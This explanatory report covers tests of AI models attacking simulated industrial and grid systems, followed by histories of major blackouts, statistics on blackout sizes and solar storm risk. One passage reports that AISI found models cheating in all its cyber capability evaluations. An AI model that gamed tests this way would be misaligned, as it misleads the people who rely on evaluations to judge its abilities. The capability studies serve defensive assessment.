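In July, AISI found that the leading models that anyone can download performed about as well as the best restricted models from four to seven months earlier. People can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Its developer later released it for download.

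Two companies tested models on industrial systems in autumn 2026, but their results are less transparent. The US consulting firm Booz Allen used an isolated laboratory with physical equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios and took just over 16 minutes to get from a breach at the network's edge to the industrial controls. As in AISI's tests, this timing starts after the initial break-in. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) also reports that models manipulated the equipment. This is a physical effect, although breaking a machine is harder than moving it.

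The security company Frenos tested AI models on planning attacks rather than carrying them out. It gave ten models information about potential targets and asked them to write complete attack plans, 2,520 times in all. Sabin reported that three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered among the most advanced succeeded in 18% to 32%. The best downloadable model from outside the United States did better than those three, at 36%.

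Such a wide gap between advanced models is odd if planning skill simply follows general ability. Some models may have refused to help, which would lower their scores even if they were capable of the task. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened. Frenos also used a fairly simple scaffold and expected a better one to raise the scores. A plan that looks complete might still fail at a plant whose equipment differs from its documents.

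### Token budgets and the pace of progress

AISI uses its shorter hacking tasks to track the speed of progress, because it had only two ranges when it made its estimates. It works out how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which means the length would grow nearly sixfold in a year instead of nearly threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

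Leaving out any one model moves the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The human times are less certain. AISI timed experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It has put The Last Ones at 14 hours of expert work in one publication and 20 in others. Only six of the short tasks take eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them, so the tasks could no longer measure the limits of those models' abilities.

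The token budget matters even more. AISI based its doubling times on 2.5 million tokens per task, to keep old and new models comparable. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget to 50 million tokens increased the task length for the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend for models from the previous year also became about 60% steeper, so each doubling took about three-eighths less time. Newer models make better use of a large budget, so tests with a small one understate both their ability and the rate of progress.

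An attacker is not bound by the token limit that testers set. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and an average run at the higher limit cost around $10. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

These trends describe general hacking skills, such as taking apart software to find its flaws. They suggest that models are getting better at reaching a plant's control network, but they do not measure how quickly models are improving at disrupting the plant's operations.

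### Digital substations

In a digital substation, the protective relays, breakers and measuring devices exchange data over a computer network. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks set in such substations. Thirty tasks involved interpreting configuration files and 30 involved recorded network traffic. In the remaining 21, the model had to interact with a simulated substation device, for example by opening a breaker. A program checked the model's answer, the state of the device, or both.

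GPT-5.1 had the highest overall score, 86.4%. The downloadable model Qwen3.5 scored 76.6%, close to two other mid-ranking models, and the small GPT-5 nano scored 43.3%. Most models read the configuration files well but had more trouble with the live device. They lost track of multi-step exchanges and often tried to change read-only values.

The researchers also wrote tools that turn the industrial communications into simple commands, and compared results on the live tasks with and without these tools.

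| Model | Live tasks, without special tools | Live tasks, with special tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% |

Keppler and colleagues conclude that models still struggle to operate live systems, and report low accuracy on the tasks with the most serious effects. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's score of 98.1%, unless they mean mainly the weaker models or the runs without tools. Judging by the scores, much of the difficulty seems to have come from the format of the messages. A skilled attacker could overcome this by writing similar tools once, and could then reuse them or share them with people who could not write their own.

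All five models are at least several months old, so newer ones may succeed where they failed. Even in 2025, an AI agent reached the top ten among more than 1,000 teams in a 48-hour industrial security contest, according to its developers (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025, *Cybersecurity AI in OT*). The contest covered skills such as analysing malware and investigating network traffic, which defenders need at least as much as attackers do.

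### A simulated water treatment plant

The same abilities can help a utility find its weaknesses. In summer 2025, researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) used Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Defenders imitate attacks to learn which ones their alarms miss. After changing their defences, they can repeat the same attack to check whether the change worked.

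Researchers described an attack in ordinary language, and Claude turned the description into a sequence of actions, using tools the researchers had prepared. PNNL estimated that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. In one run, a prepared tool failed and Claude switched to another known method without help.

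Saving that much time could let a utility test itself more often. A small security team might manage one or two three-week exercises a year, but it could repeat an exercise that takes an afternoon after every important change to the network.

However, the laboratory estimated this figure rather than timing people with and without the model, and it is unclear whether the three hours include preparing the tools. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. The people using Claude were specialists with a purpose-built simulation, and an attacker without that expertise or simulation would probably save less time.

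### Whether AI helps novices

AISI's ranges, CritBench and the Frenos tests measure what models can do, but not how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. To measure how much AI helps a novice, researchers would give the same industrial task to two randomly chosen groups of beginners, one with a model and one without, and compare the results. Zorz notes that AISI also did not measure how much the models in the Zero Energy test would help a human attacker.

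*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the American research organisation RAND, covers hacking in general. It finds that people without technical skills may be daunted by installing an AI agent that can run its own programs, but that this barrier is falling quickly, partly because chatbots can talk them through it. RAND also saw one model save time and money by building on another model's progress in breaking into a system. A beginner could benefit in the same way from an earlier break-in that a utility had only partly cleaned up.

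A model that can carry out a whole attack reduces the need for a skilled user. In the Cooling Tower runs that succeeded, nobody had to guide the model from step to step. But AISI had supplied the initial access to the network, which a novice would have to gain alone or with a model's help. The novice would also need a model whose safeguards did not block the attack.

### What the simulations leave out

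Active defenders can make AI attacks much less successful. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes attacks by AI agents on several simulated networks, first without defenders and then with an AI defender. Without a defender, the attackers' success ranged from 41% to 100%. When Claude Opus 4.6 defended a simulated military network of 15 computers, the attacker took over none of them. On a corporate network, the defender tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of computers lost by 45%. Many water utilities have nobody watching the network at night, so the undefended results may be more realistic for them.

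Scores can also be too high because models cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets credit by exploiting a quirk of the test, its score overstates what it could do elsewhere, although the same behavior might help it find an unexpected way through a real network.

A simulated network may be harder to attack than the most weakly defended real systems. The attackers who disrupted American water systems in July 2026 targeted controllers that were exposed to the internet, so they did not have to get through an office network first. A model that failed the Cooling Tower test might still have been able to carry out that kind of attack.

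Well-protected plants have safeguards that these tests mostly lack, including separate safety systems and operators who notice when a pump sounds wrong. In an invented example, an attacker has a 10% chance of getting into such a plant's office network, a 30% chance of then reaching and commanding the controls, and a 20% chance that the safety systems and operators fail to prevent damage. The overall chance of damage is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.6%. A model that completed the middle stage every time would raise it only to 2%, unless it also raised the other two chances. To raise the last one, it would need to know how that particular plant's process works.

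CritBench counts a task as complete when the simulated device registers the change, such as an open breaker. On a real grid, power may still reach customers by another route, or a crew may close the breaker by hand. The score therefore measures whether a model can issue the command, not how many customers would lose power or for how long.

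## Outage records from weather, equipment failure and operator error

Weather caused 80% of the major power cuts that American utilities reported from 2000 to 2023, or 1,755 events, according to *Weather-related power outages rising*, an analysis by the US non-profit Climate Central. All other causes, including worn-out equipment, human error and attack, accounted for about 440. Thunderstorms and other severe weather made up 58% of the weather-related cuts, winter storms 23% and tropical cyclones 14%. Hurricanes cause a small share of all cuts but most of the long-lasting ones, according to Axios' *Extreme weather is making power outages trend higher* (2024).

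### What the counts include

Weather-related power cuts roughly doubled between 2000–2009 and 2014–2023, according to *New report shows striking increase in weather-related power outages in Maine* (2024). The rise is probably real, but the data overstate it somewhat because the threshold for a major cut, at least 50,000 customers affected or 300 megawatts interrupted, stays fixed while the population grows. A storm that cuts off 5% of a utility's customers counts if the utility has 1,050,000 customers (52,500 lose power) but not if it has 950,000 (47,500 lose power). The recorded causes are also imprecise. Utilities often describe the weather by judgement instead of by measured thresholds, according to Climate Central (2022), whose analysts had to reclassify some events.

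A count of events also gives a two-hour outage the same weight as a two-month one. The US Energy Information Administration instead measures hours without power, which averaged about 11 per US customer in 2024, nearly twice the yearly average of the previous decade. Hurricanes Beryl, Helene and Milton caused about 80% of those hours.

Europe has no equally simple percentage, because national regulators define exceptional events differently. Storms cause large outages there too, and Storm Éowyn left 768,000 Irish customers without power in January 2025. But the recent blackouts that took down whole national grids began with faults in how the grids were operated. In June 2024, overheated lines too close to vegetation started a collapse across Albania, Montenegro, Bosnia and part of Croatia. Excessive voltage brought down the grids in Spain and Portugal. It later caused a blackout in North Macedonia,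 according to an official inquiry that Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026.

### North America, 14 August 2003

The blackout of August 2003 affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and parts of the United States had no power for four days. The day was hot but not unusually so. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) found that at 3:05 p.m. the grid in northern Ohio could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures.

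By then, the people monitoring the grid could no longer see much of what was happening on it. An analyst at the regional coordinator had switched off the automatic runs of a program that estimates the grid's condition while he fixed a fault, and he forgot to switch them back on before going to lunch. At FirstEnergy, the utility serving the Cleveland–Akron area, the control-room alarms stopped working at about 2:14 p.m., and the operators didn't realise it for over an hour. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that servers had failed, but not that the alarms had failed with them.

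Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., relays disconnected three high-voltage lines that had touched trees FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. None of the lines was overloaded, and the first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and smaller lines began to fail. Neighbouring companies and a power plant phoned FirstEnergy about possible line failures, but its operators did not work out what was happening.

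At 4:05:57 p.m., a fourth major power line disconnected under a heavy overload. Investigators calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then could have prevented the wider blackout, which interrupted 61,800 megawatts. FirstEnergy had no automatic system to cut demand, and its operators did not try to do it manually.

After that, the collapse spread too fast for people to stop it. Many relays disconnect a line when its current is high and its voltage low, because that combination usually means a short circuit. Lines in a failing grid can show the same readings without a short circuit, so relays disconnected healthy lines and shifted their load onto others. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The collapse stopped once enough lines had disconnected to separate the north-east from the rest of the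 grid. Most of New England kept its power because supply and demand there happened to balance again.

Trees also helped start a blackout in the western United States in August 1996, which affected 7.5 million people. Operators there, too, had been unaware for about an hour that their grid was no longer secure.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian grid failed when its lines were lightly loaded and its voltage was too high, almost the reverse of conditions in Ohio. The difference comes from reactive power, energy that flows back and forth in alternating-current circuits, raising the voltage where equipment produces it and lowering the voltage where equipment absorbs it. A line absorbs more reactive power than it produces when heavily loaded and becomes a net producer when lightly loaded.

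Just after noon, power flows in Spain began to oscillate. In the lecture *Iberian blackout*, Bialek (2026), an engineer at Imperial College London, blames the first oscillation on faulty controls at a solar plant. In a second, at 12:19, the Iberian grid oscillated against the grid of eastern Europe. Operators followed the agreed procedure and damped both oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, but this also left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose.

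Spain had few ways to bring the voltage down quickly. Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required. Operators could also lower the voltage with large coils called shunt reactors, but had to switch them by hand. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) found that only about 58% of the coils' capacity was in use at 12:32. The rest of the sequence took less than half a minute.

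| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer disconnects, removing 355 megawatts of generation in southern Spain |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants producing 727 megawatts disconnect |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants producing 928 megawatts disconnect |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia falls out of step with the European grid, and automatic switches cut off customers |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
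| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops exporting power to France |

In the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, every plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so losing it raised the voltage at the next plant's relays, according to *The Iberian Blackout* (2025). Some relays also acted too early. When the first transformer disconnected, the transmission grid beside it was at 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's limit of 435 kilovolts, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025).

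Automatic systems then cut off customers to stop the frequency from falling. Those customers had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them pushed the voltage up further and more generators disconnected. In Ohio, by contrast, cutting off customers could have kept the grid from collapsing.

The grid collapse in Spain and Portugal interrupted about 31,500 megawatts, according to Digital Substation. The link to Morocco was live again at 13:04 and one link to France at 13:35, PAC World reports, but it took until 10 p.m. to restore power to nearly half of the supply area. Heise's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports at least seven indirect deaths, three of them from carbon monoxide produced by emergency generators.

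The chair of ENTSO-E's board said nothing in the findings indicated a cyberattack, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. That conclusion seems sound, since the known faults are enough to explain the collapse. But Bialek says engineers still do not know why many of the smaller generators disconnected, because grid operators can barely observe them.

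### Texas, Puerto Rico and Asheville

In February 2021, extreme cold froze power plants and gas equipment in Texas just as people needed heating. The grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, generators could have started to disconnect automatically, which might have blacked out most of the state for weeks. Operators prevented this by ordering power cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days.

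Texas attributed 246 deaths to the 2021 winter storm, about two-thirds of them to cold. A BuzzFeed News analysis of excess deaths estimated about 700. The Iberian blackout was total and affected far more people, but it happened on a mild spring day and was over by the next morning. Deaths seem to depend more on the outdoor temperature and the length of the outage than on the number of customers who lose power.

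The freeze also disrupted water service for more than 14 million Texans. Pipes burst, treatment plants lost power, and utilities that lost pressure told customers to boil their water. The water losses would have been smaller if the power had stayed on, but the cold alone would still have caused some.

Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, cut off power to nearly all of the island's roughly 1.5 million electricity customers. Power returned to the last of them about 11 months later. Repairs were slow because the storm had knocked down lines across mountainous country, the utility was bankrupt and had neglected maintenance for years, and materials had to come by sea. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the six months after the storm, against an initial official count of 64. The estimate covers every effect of the hurricane, and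 nobody knows exactly how many people would have lived if the power had come back sooner.

Asheville, North Carolina, had a similar experience with water. On 27 September 2024, floods from Hurricane Helene washed away the large pipes leading from its main reservoir, including a bypass that the city had buried deep after floods in 2004. Crews restored running water to most customers within about three weeks, but it was not safe to drink because the treatment plant, built for very clear mountain water, could not properly filter water with so much fine mud in it. The city lifted its boil-water notice on 18 November, after more than seven weeks, compared with less than a week for Richmond's water crisis.

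### A drought and the food supply

A weather shock can hit thousands of farms at once. In May 2012, the US Department of Agriculture expected American farmers to harvest 14.8 billion bushels of maize. Drought cut the harvest to about 10.8 billion, 27% below the forecast, and crop insurers paid out about $17 billion for that year's losses across all crops.

US food prices rose only 1.4% in 2013 after the drought, because the crop makes up a small part of the retail price of most food, and because stocks, trade and changes in animal feed absorbed much of the shortage. Poorer countries that import grain have less protection, since their people spend more of their income on food. The drought reduced the food supply far more than any known cyberattack has, but it did so over months, so buyers had time to adjust. A sudden halt in deliveries would give them less time, though the food would still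 exist.

### Why rare blackouts carry so much of the harm

Blackout sizes have what statisticians call a heavy tail, meaning that enormous events are rare but much more common than one would guess from the ordinary ones. Researchers describe the tail with a power law:

P(X > x) = x^(−α), for x ≥ 1

Here x is the size of an event divided by the threshold for a large event, and P(X > x) is the share of large events bigger than x. A lower exponent α means a heavier tail, in which the share of events falls more slowly as size increases. An exponential distribution, P(X > x) = e^(−k(x−1)), falls much faster. The table uses α = 1, the value *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* found for the power lost in North American blackouts, and sets k so that both formulas give 10% at ten times the threshold.

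| Size of event | Share of large events that exceed it, power law | Share that exceed it, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the threshold | 50% | 77% |
| 10 times | 10% | 10% |
| 20 times | 5% | 0.8% |
| 100 times | 1% | 1 in 100 billion |

A planner who had seen only the smaller events could easily choose the wrong curve, because the exponential and the power law differ only modestly at twice the threshold. Under the exponential, a disaster 100 times the threshold is practically impossible, while under the power law, one in every 100 large events reaches that size.

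If α = 1, the same formula implies that among 1,000 large events, about 900 are between 1 and 10 times the threshold, 90 are between 10 and 100 times, nine are between 100 and 1,000 times, and one is larger still. The events in each of the first three groups add up to about 2,300 times the threshold, so the nine in the third group do as much total harm as the 900 in the first.

Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, fitted the power law to records from five American utilities, measuring events by minutes of lost service per customer. The exponents ranged from 0.71 to 1.44. At 0.71, events in each tenfold size range cause nearly twice as much total harm as those in the range below, while at 1.44 they cause about a third as much. The claim that rare events dominate is therefore much stronger for some utilities than for others. The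 worst event at one utility in the north-east caused 820 minutes of lost service per customer, about 7,200 times its threshold. At the utility with the highest exponent, which serves a mostly urban area around Boston, the worst event was about 51 times the threshold.

European blackouts look similar. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) cites a fit to seven years of European data with exponents of 1.7 for energy and 2.1 for power. Such fits usually describe the density of events, whose exponent is one higher than the α in the formula here, so α would be about 0.7 for energy and 1.1 for power.

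The average event size is of little use to planners when the tail is this heavy. If α is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average, because ever larger events keep pulling it up. Real grids do have a limit, which Ahmad and Dobson assumed to be every customer losing power for a month. Even with that limit, they calculated that for four of the five utilities a reasonably stable average would take at least 100 times as many events as their own measure, which averages the logarithms of the sizes. If their measure needs two years of records, the plain average would need at least 200 years. Taking logarithms turns the power law into an exponential, so a single very large storm no longer dominates the result.

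Researchers disagree about why blackout sizes have a heavy tail. One theory is that rising demand and pressure to save money keep pushing grids towards the point where a small fault can spread. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) argues instead that blackout sizes follow city sizes, which also have a heavy tail, and finds similar power-law exponents for the two in US data. If that is right, more spare capacity might make blackouts rarer but leave their sizes just as uneven.

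Most known cyberattacks on utilities have been small, but that does not rule out much larger ones. Most power cuts are small too, and they would not have shown how large the blackout after Hurricane Maria could be. There have been too few large attacks to tell whether the harm from attacks has as heavy a tail as the harm from power cuts.

### What storms can teach about attacks

An attacker faces the same grid, which on most days survives the loss of a line. FirstEnergy's alarm failure is the closest accidental equivalent to an attack that stops control-room operators from seeing the state of the grid. It led to a blackout only because three lines also failed and the operators missed several phone calls.

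Recovery from an attack that only switches equipment off should resemble Iberia's more than Puerto Rico's, where crews had to rebuild much of the grid. Hackers can damage some machines, but they cannot blow down thousands of poles or wash away a water main, so weather can still destroy more ordinary equipment.

Storm records, however many storms they cover, cannot show how often a well-informed attacker would succeed, because an attacker can choose which equipment to disable. Suppose a grid has 100 lines and only one pair whose simultaneous loss would start a cascade. There are 4,950 possible pairs, so events that removed two lines at random would hit the dangerous pair once in 4,950 times on average. An attacker who knew the pair and could reach both lines would need one attempt. The example simplifies both cases, since real storms tend to hit neighbouring lines together and few attackers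 would know a grid so well.

Unlike weather, attackers can adapt to defences. A utility that raises its flood walls is safer in the next flood of the same height, but an attacker who finds one route closed can look for another, wait for a heatwave, or come back while crews are still making repairs. An attack can also come without warning, whereas hurricanes usually give several days' notice.

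## Solar storms and nuclear electromagnetic pulse

A geomagnetic storm, a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field by solar activity, can drive currents through power lines across a continent. One blacked out Quebec in March 1989. The largest on record came in 1859, before power grids existed. Published estimates of the chance of another storm that size range from well under 1% to more than 10% per decade, and engineers disagree about whether it would cut power for hours or for years.

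### From the Sun to the transformer

A solar storm starts when the Sun throws out a coronal mass ejection, a cloud of electrically charged gas that carries its own magnetic field. Most of these clouds miss the Earth. When one hits, the damage depends heavily on the direction of its magnetic field. A field that points south links up with the Earth's field and lets in a great deal of energy.

That energy strengthens the electric currents high in the atmosphere that accompany the aurora. As these currents fluctuate, they change the magnetic field at the ground, which induces a voltage. The voltage is higher where the field changes quickly and where the rock below conducts electricity poorly. It may be only a few volts per kilometre, but high-voltage lines are long and have very little resistance. In a hypothetical example, 2 volts per kilometre along a 200-kilometre line would produce 400 volts.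 If the line, the transformers at its ends and the ground had a combined resistance of 4 ohms, 100 amperes would flow.

This current changes so slowly that the grid's equipment responds to it as direct current. It enters and leaves the grid through the transformers' earth connections. A transformer's steel core is built for magnetism that swings equally in both directions, but the nearly steady current shifts the swing to one side. During one half of every cycle, the steel then cannot hold any more magnetism, which engineers call half-cycle saturation.

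Saturated transformers absorb a lot of reactive power, which lowers the voltage, whereas in Iberia in 2025 the voltage rose. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (2026) describes how this extra demand for reactive power can end in voltage collapse. Saturated transformers also distort the current, which may cause relays to disconnect healthy equipment as if it were faulty. Magnetic flux that leaks out of the core heats the windings and nearby steelwork, and the heat can burn the insulation or age it early.

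### The storms of 1859, 1989, 2003 and 2024

The English astronomer Richard Carrington saw a huge solar flare about 18 hours before the September 1859 storm now named after him. People saw auroras in the tropics. Telegraph wires across Europe and North America failed, and some caught fire, according to Physics Today's *Geomagnetic storms could get worse than we thought* (2026). Some telegraph stations were unusable for hours, but there is no evidence that this affected the economy.

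The storm of 13 March 1989 brought down Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds. According to *Relaxation Based Modeling of GMD Induced Cascading Failures in PowerModelsGMD.jl* (2021), the storm drove large currents through the province's long lines because they cross highly resistive rock, and equipment that supported the voltage failed first. The grid then lost its connection to a group of large hydroelectric dams, and six million people lost power. Most had it back after nine hours, according to Roodman's review for the charity evaluator GiveWell, *The risk of geomagnetic storms to the grid* (2015). The sudden disconnection of the dams also caused a voltage surge that damaged two large transformers.

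Sweden's blackout of 30 October 2003 was much smaller. About 50,000 customers in and around Malmö lost power for 20 to 50 minutes after an oversensitive relay reacted to the distorted current and disconnected a line. Geomagnetic activity causes grid problems on this scale fairly often. *Disturbances in the U.S. electric grid associated with geomagnetic activity* (2013) attributes about 4% of the grid disturbances reported to the US government between 1992 and 2010 to strong geomagnetic activity.

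The strongest solar storm in 20 years began on 10 May 2024. Researchers named it after Jennifer Gannon, a space-weather scientist. *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA* (Griffin, Knipp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the North American power grid came through reasonably well, after nearly 35 years of planning for severe storms. Farmers had more trouble, because the storm disturbed the part of the upper atmosphere that satellite navigation signals pass through. They told researchers at UCAR, a US consortium for atmospheric research, that tractors steering by those signals veered 10 to 20 metres off course or lost their position entirely.

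The Gannon solar storm hit during planting season, when bad weather had already put many farms behind. Forecasters had warned airlines and power companies but had not realised that farmers were at risk, according to MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars* (2026). Many farmers assumed their machines had broken. One farmer in Minnesota said her machine had no manual setting for planting.

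Griffin and colleagues estimated that late planting reduced the maize harvest in 12 states by 17 million to 424 million bushels, worth $70 million to $1.7 billion. The range is wide because nobody counted the farms that had to stop, so the researchers assumed what share of them did. Even the highest estimate is about a tenth of the shortfall in the 2012 drought.

Another strong storm in November 2025 caused positioning errors of more than 10 metres in parts of the United States, according to Space Daily's *November 2025 geomagnetic superstorm 30 ft GPS errors (farming impacts)*. Researchers warned that the same storm in spring could have cost farmers hundreds of millions of dollars.

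Solar storms can also be mistaken for attacks. In 1967, a solar storm jammed American early-warning radars, and US leaders suspected the Soviet Union until solar forecasters identified the storm as the cause, according to Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine.

### From return periods to probabilities

A return period is the average time between events of at least a given size. If storms arrive independently and at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in t years is

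P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

where T is the return period in years.

| Time span | Chance of a 100-year storm | Chance of a 500-year storm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 10 years | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 50 years | 39% | 9.5% |
| 100 years | 63% | 18% |

A century can easily pass without a 100-year storm, but the chance of one in any given decade is almost one in ten. These odds are based on a constant rate of storms, which is a simplification because storms cluster and the Sun's activity rises and falls over about 11 years.

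### The odds of another Carrington storm

Scientists usually measure storms by the Dst index, which tracks in nanotesla (nT) how far the Earth's magnetic field weakens near the equator. Stronger storms have more negative values. The 1989 storm reached −589 nT, and a common estimate for the 1859 Carrington storm is −850 nT. Hourly records begin in 1957 and contain nothing that strong, so researchers have to extrapolate from weaker storms.

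The best-known estimate, from Riley's *On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events* (2012), is about 12% a decade, or a return period of 78 years. Riley assumed that the frequency of storms follows a power law, the heavy-tailed formula that also fits blackout sizes, and that the law holds beyond the strongest storms in the data.

Moriña, Serra and colleagues (2019), in *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm*, put the chance of such a storm at only 0.92% a decade. Estimates like this depend heavily on the curve assumed to relate a storm's intensity to its frequency. Their model gives 1.78 storms a year beyond −200 nT and 1.63 a decade beyond −400 nT, so doubling the intensity makes storms about 11 times rarer. A power law would apply the same factor to the next doubling and predict a storm beyond −800 nT about every 67 years. Their model predicts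 one about every 730 years, because its frequencies fall much faster for large storms. They also tested an exponential tail against a power law and found that the exponential fitted the records better.

Roodman noticed that the most extreme events fall below the fitted line in each of Riley's graphs, which suggests that the line exaggerates the risk. He used a statistical method designed for extremes and estimated the risk at about 0.3% a decade. Riley and Love later tried two curves in *Extreme geomagnetic storms* (2017). The power law gave 10.3%, and a lognormal curve, which falls faster at the extreme end, gave 3.0%.

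The choice of records and the method of fitting the curve evidently matter too, not just the curve's shape. *On the lognormality of historical magnetic-storm intensity statistics* (Love, Rigler and colleagues, 2015) also used a lognormal curve but still estimated 1.13 Carrington-size storms a century, or about an 11% chance per decade.

| Estimate | Assumed curve or method | Chance per decade | 95% range |
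|---|---|---|---|
| Riley (2012) | Power law | 12% | Not given |
| Love and colleagues (2015) | Lognormal | 11% (converted) | 4% to 21% |
| Riley and Love | Power law | 10.3% | 0.9% to 18.7% |
| Riley and Love | Lognormal | 3.0% | 0.6% to 9.0% |
| Moriña and colleagues | Weibull waiting times | 0.92% | 0.46% to 1.88% |
| Roodman | Extreme value theory | About 0.3% | 0% to 8.6% |

Researchers also disagree about how strong the 1859 storm was. An early estimate of −1,760 nT came from a single observatory in Bombay. Readings from one station can be misleading. *A Carrington-like geomagnetic storm observed in the 21st century* (2015) found that a Hungarian observatory recorded a very similar disturbance in October 2003, during a storm that was much weaker worldwide. Yermolaev, Lodkina and colleagues (2012), in *Occurrence rate of extreme magnetic storms*, used the higher Bombay figure and estimated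 that such a storm occurs about once in 500 years. For a storm of that intensity, Riley's approach gives a probability of 1.5% per decade and Moriña and colleagues' gives 0.0005%, a 3,000-fold difference.

Even a simple count depends on its start date. One Carrington storm in the 153 years from 1859 to 2012 implies a 6.3% chance per decade. Roodman objects that this period begins with the event being counted. Starting in 1800 would lower the figure to 4.6%. But his own records leave out 1859, which biases his estimate downward, and he recommends paying most attention to the top of his range. Most central estimates fall between 1% and 10% per decade, and the records are too short to narrow that range much.

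Another storm as strong as Quebec's is much more likely. *Extreme-event magnetic storm probabilities derived from rank statistics of historical Dst intensities* (Love, 2021) put the chance of a stronger one at about 25% per solar cycle, or 23% a decade. *A Risk Assessment Framework for the Socioeconomic Impacts of Electricity Transmission Infrastructure* cites an estimate of 37% a decade for a comparable one.

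Two studies from July 2026 reopened the question of how strong solar storms can get. Earlier measurements suggested that the Earth's response levels off as the solar wind, the stream of gas from the Sun, gets stronger. A team led by Nithin Sivadas of NASA argued in *Nature* that this limit is an illusion. Spacecraft measure the wind far upstream of the Earth, and when they record an extreme value, the wind that reaches the Earth is usually weaker. After correcting for this, the team found no levelling off, which means extreme storms could be nearly twice as intense as researchers had thought.

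Love, Rigler and colleagues (2026), in *Interplanetary electric fields for extreme magnetic storms*, did find that the response levels off, but they used the Dst index, while Sivadas's team used a measure of activity near the poles. They estimated that a very fast ejection that missed the Earth in July 2012 would have caused a storm of around −495 nT, weaker than the one in 1989. An earlier estimate, cited in the review *Extreme solar events* (2022), was −1,182 nT. They also concluded that a weaker solar wind than previously thought could produce a Carrington-class storm, so such storms may be more frequent.

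Both results matter more for worst-case scenarios than for the number of strong storms that ground instruments have recorded, which they don't change. Industries use these scenarios to set reliability standards, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks Geophysical Institute.

### Burned-out transformers or a short blackout

The engineer John Kappenman has made the main case that a solar storm could be catastrophic. He modelled the US grid in a storm in which the magnetic field changed about ten times as fast as it had over Quebec in 1989, and estimated that more than 300 large transformers would be at risk and more than 130 million people would lose power. A 2008 report by the US National Research Council publicised this work, along with estimates that such a storm would cost $1 trillion to $2 trillion in the first year and that recovery would take four to ten years. Large transformers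 are custom-built and spares are scarce, so losing hundreds at once could leave regions without normal service for months or years.

Roodman doubts the tenfold figure because the fastest changes seem to be brief and local. In August 1972, the magnetic field changed by 2,200 nT a minute at one place in Alberta, but by closer to 500 across much of North America. During the 2003 storm, one Norwegian station recorded a rate of 4,618 nT a minute over ten seconds, but the highest rate over a full minute anywhere in the Scandinavian network was 1,612. Changes of around 500 nT a minute over wide areas collapsed Quebec's grid, but they have never caused a humanitarian disaster. By most measures, the Carrington storm was also less than twice as strong as recent ones.

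NERC concluded in 2012 that the most likely worst case from a solar storm is voltage collapse. Relays would disconnect most transformers before they overheated, and operators could restart the grid within hours or days. Early collapse can therefore protect a grid's equipment. The field strength needed for collapse varies by grid. *Effect of Geomagnetic Storms on a Power Network at Mid Latitudes* (2023), a study of Iran's grid, cites a simulation in which collapse required at least 13 volts per kilometre.

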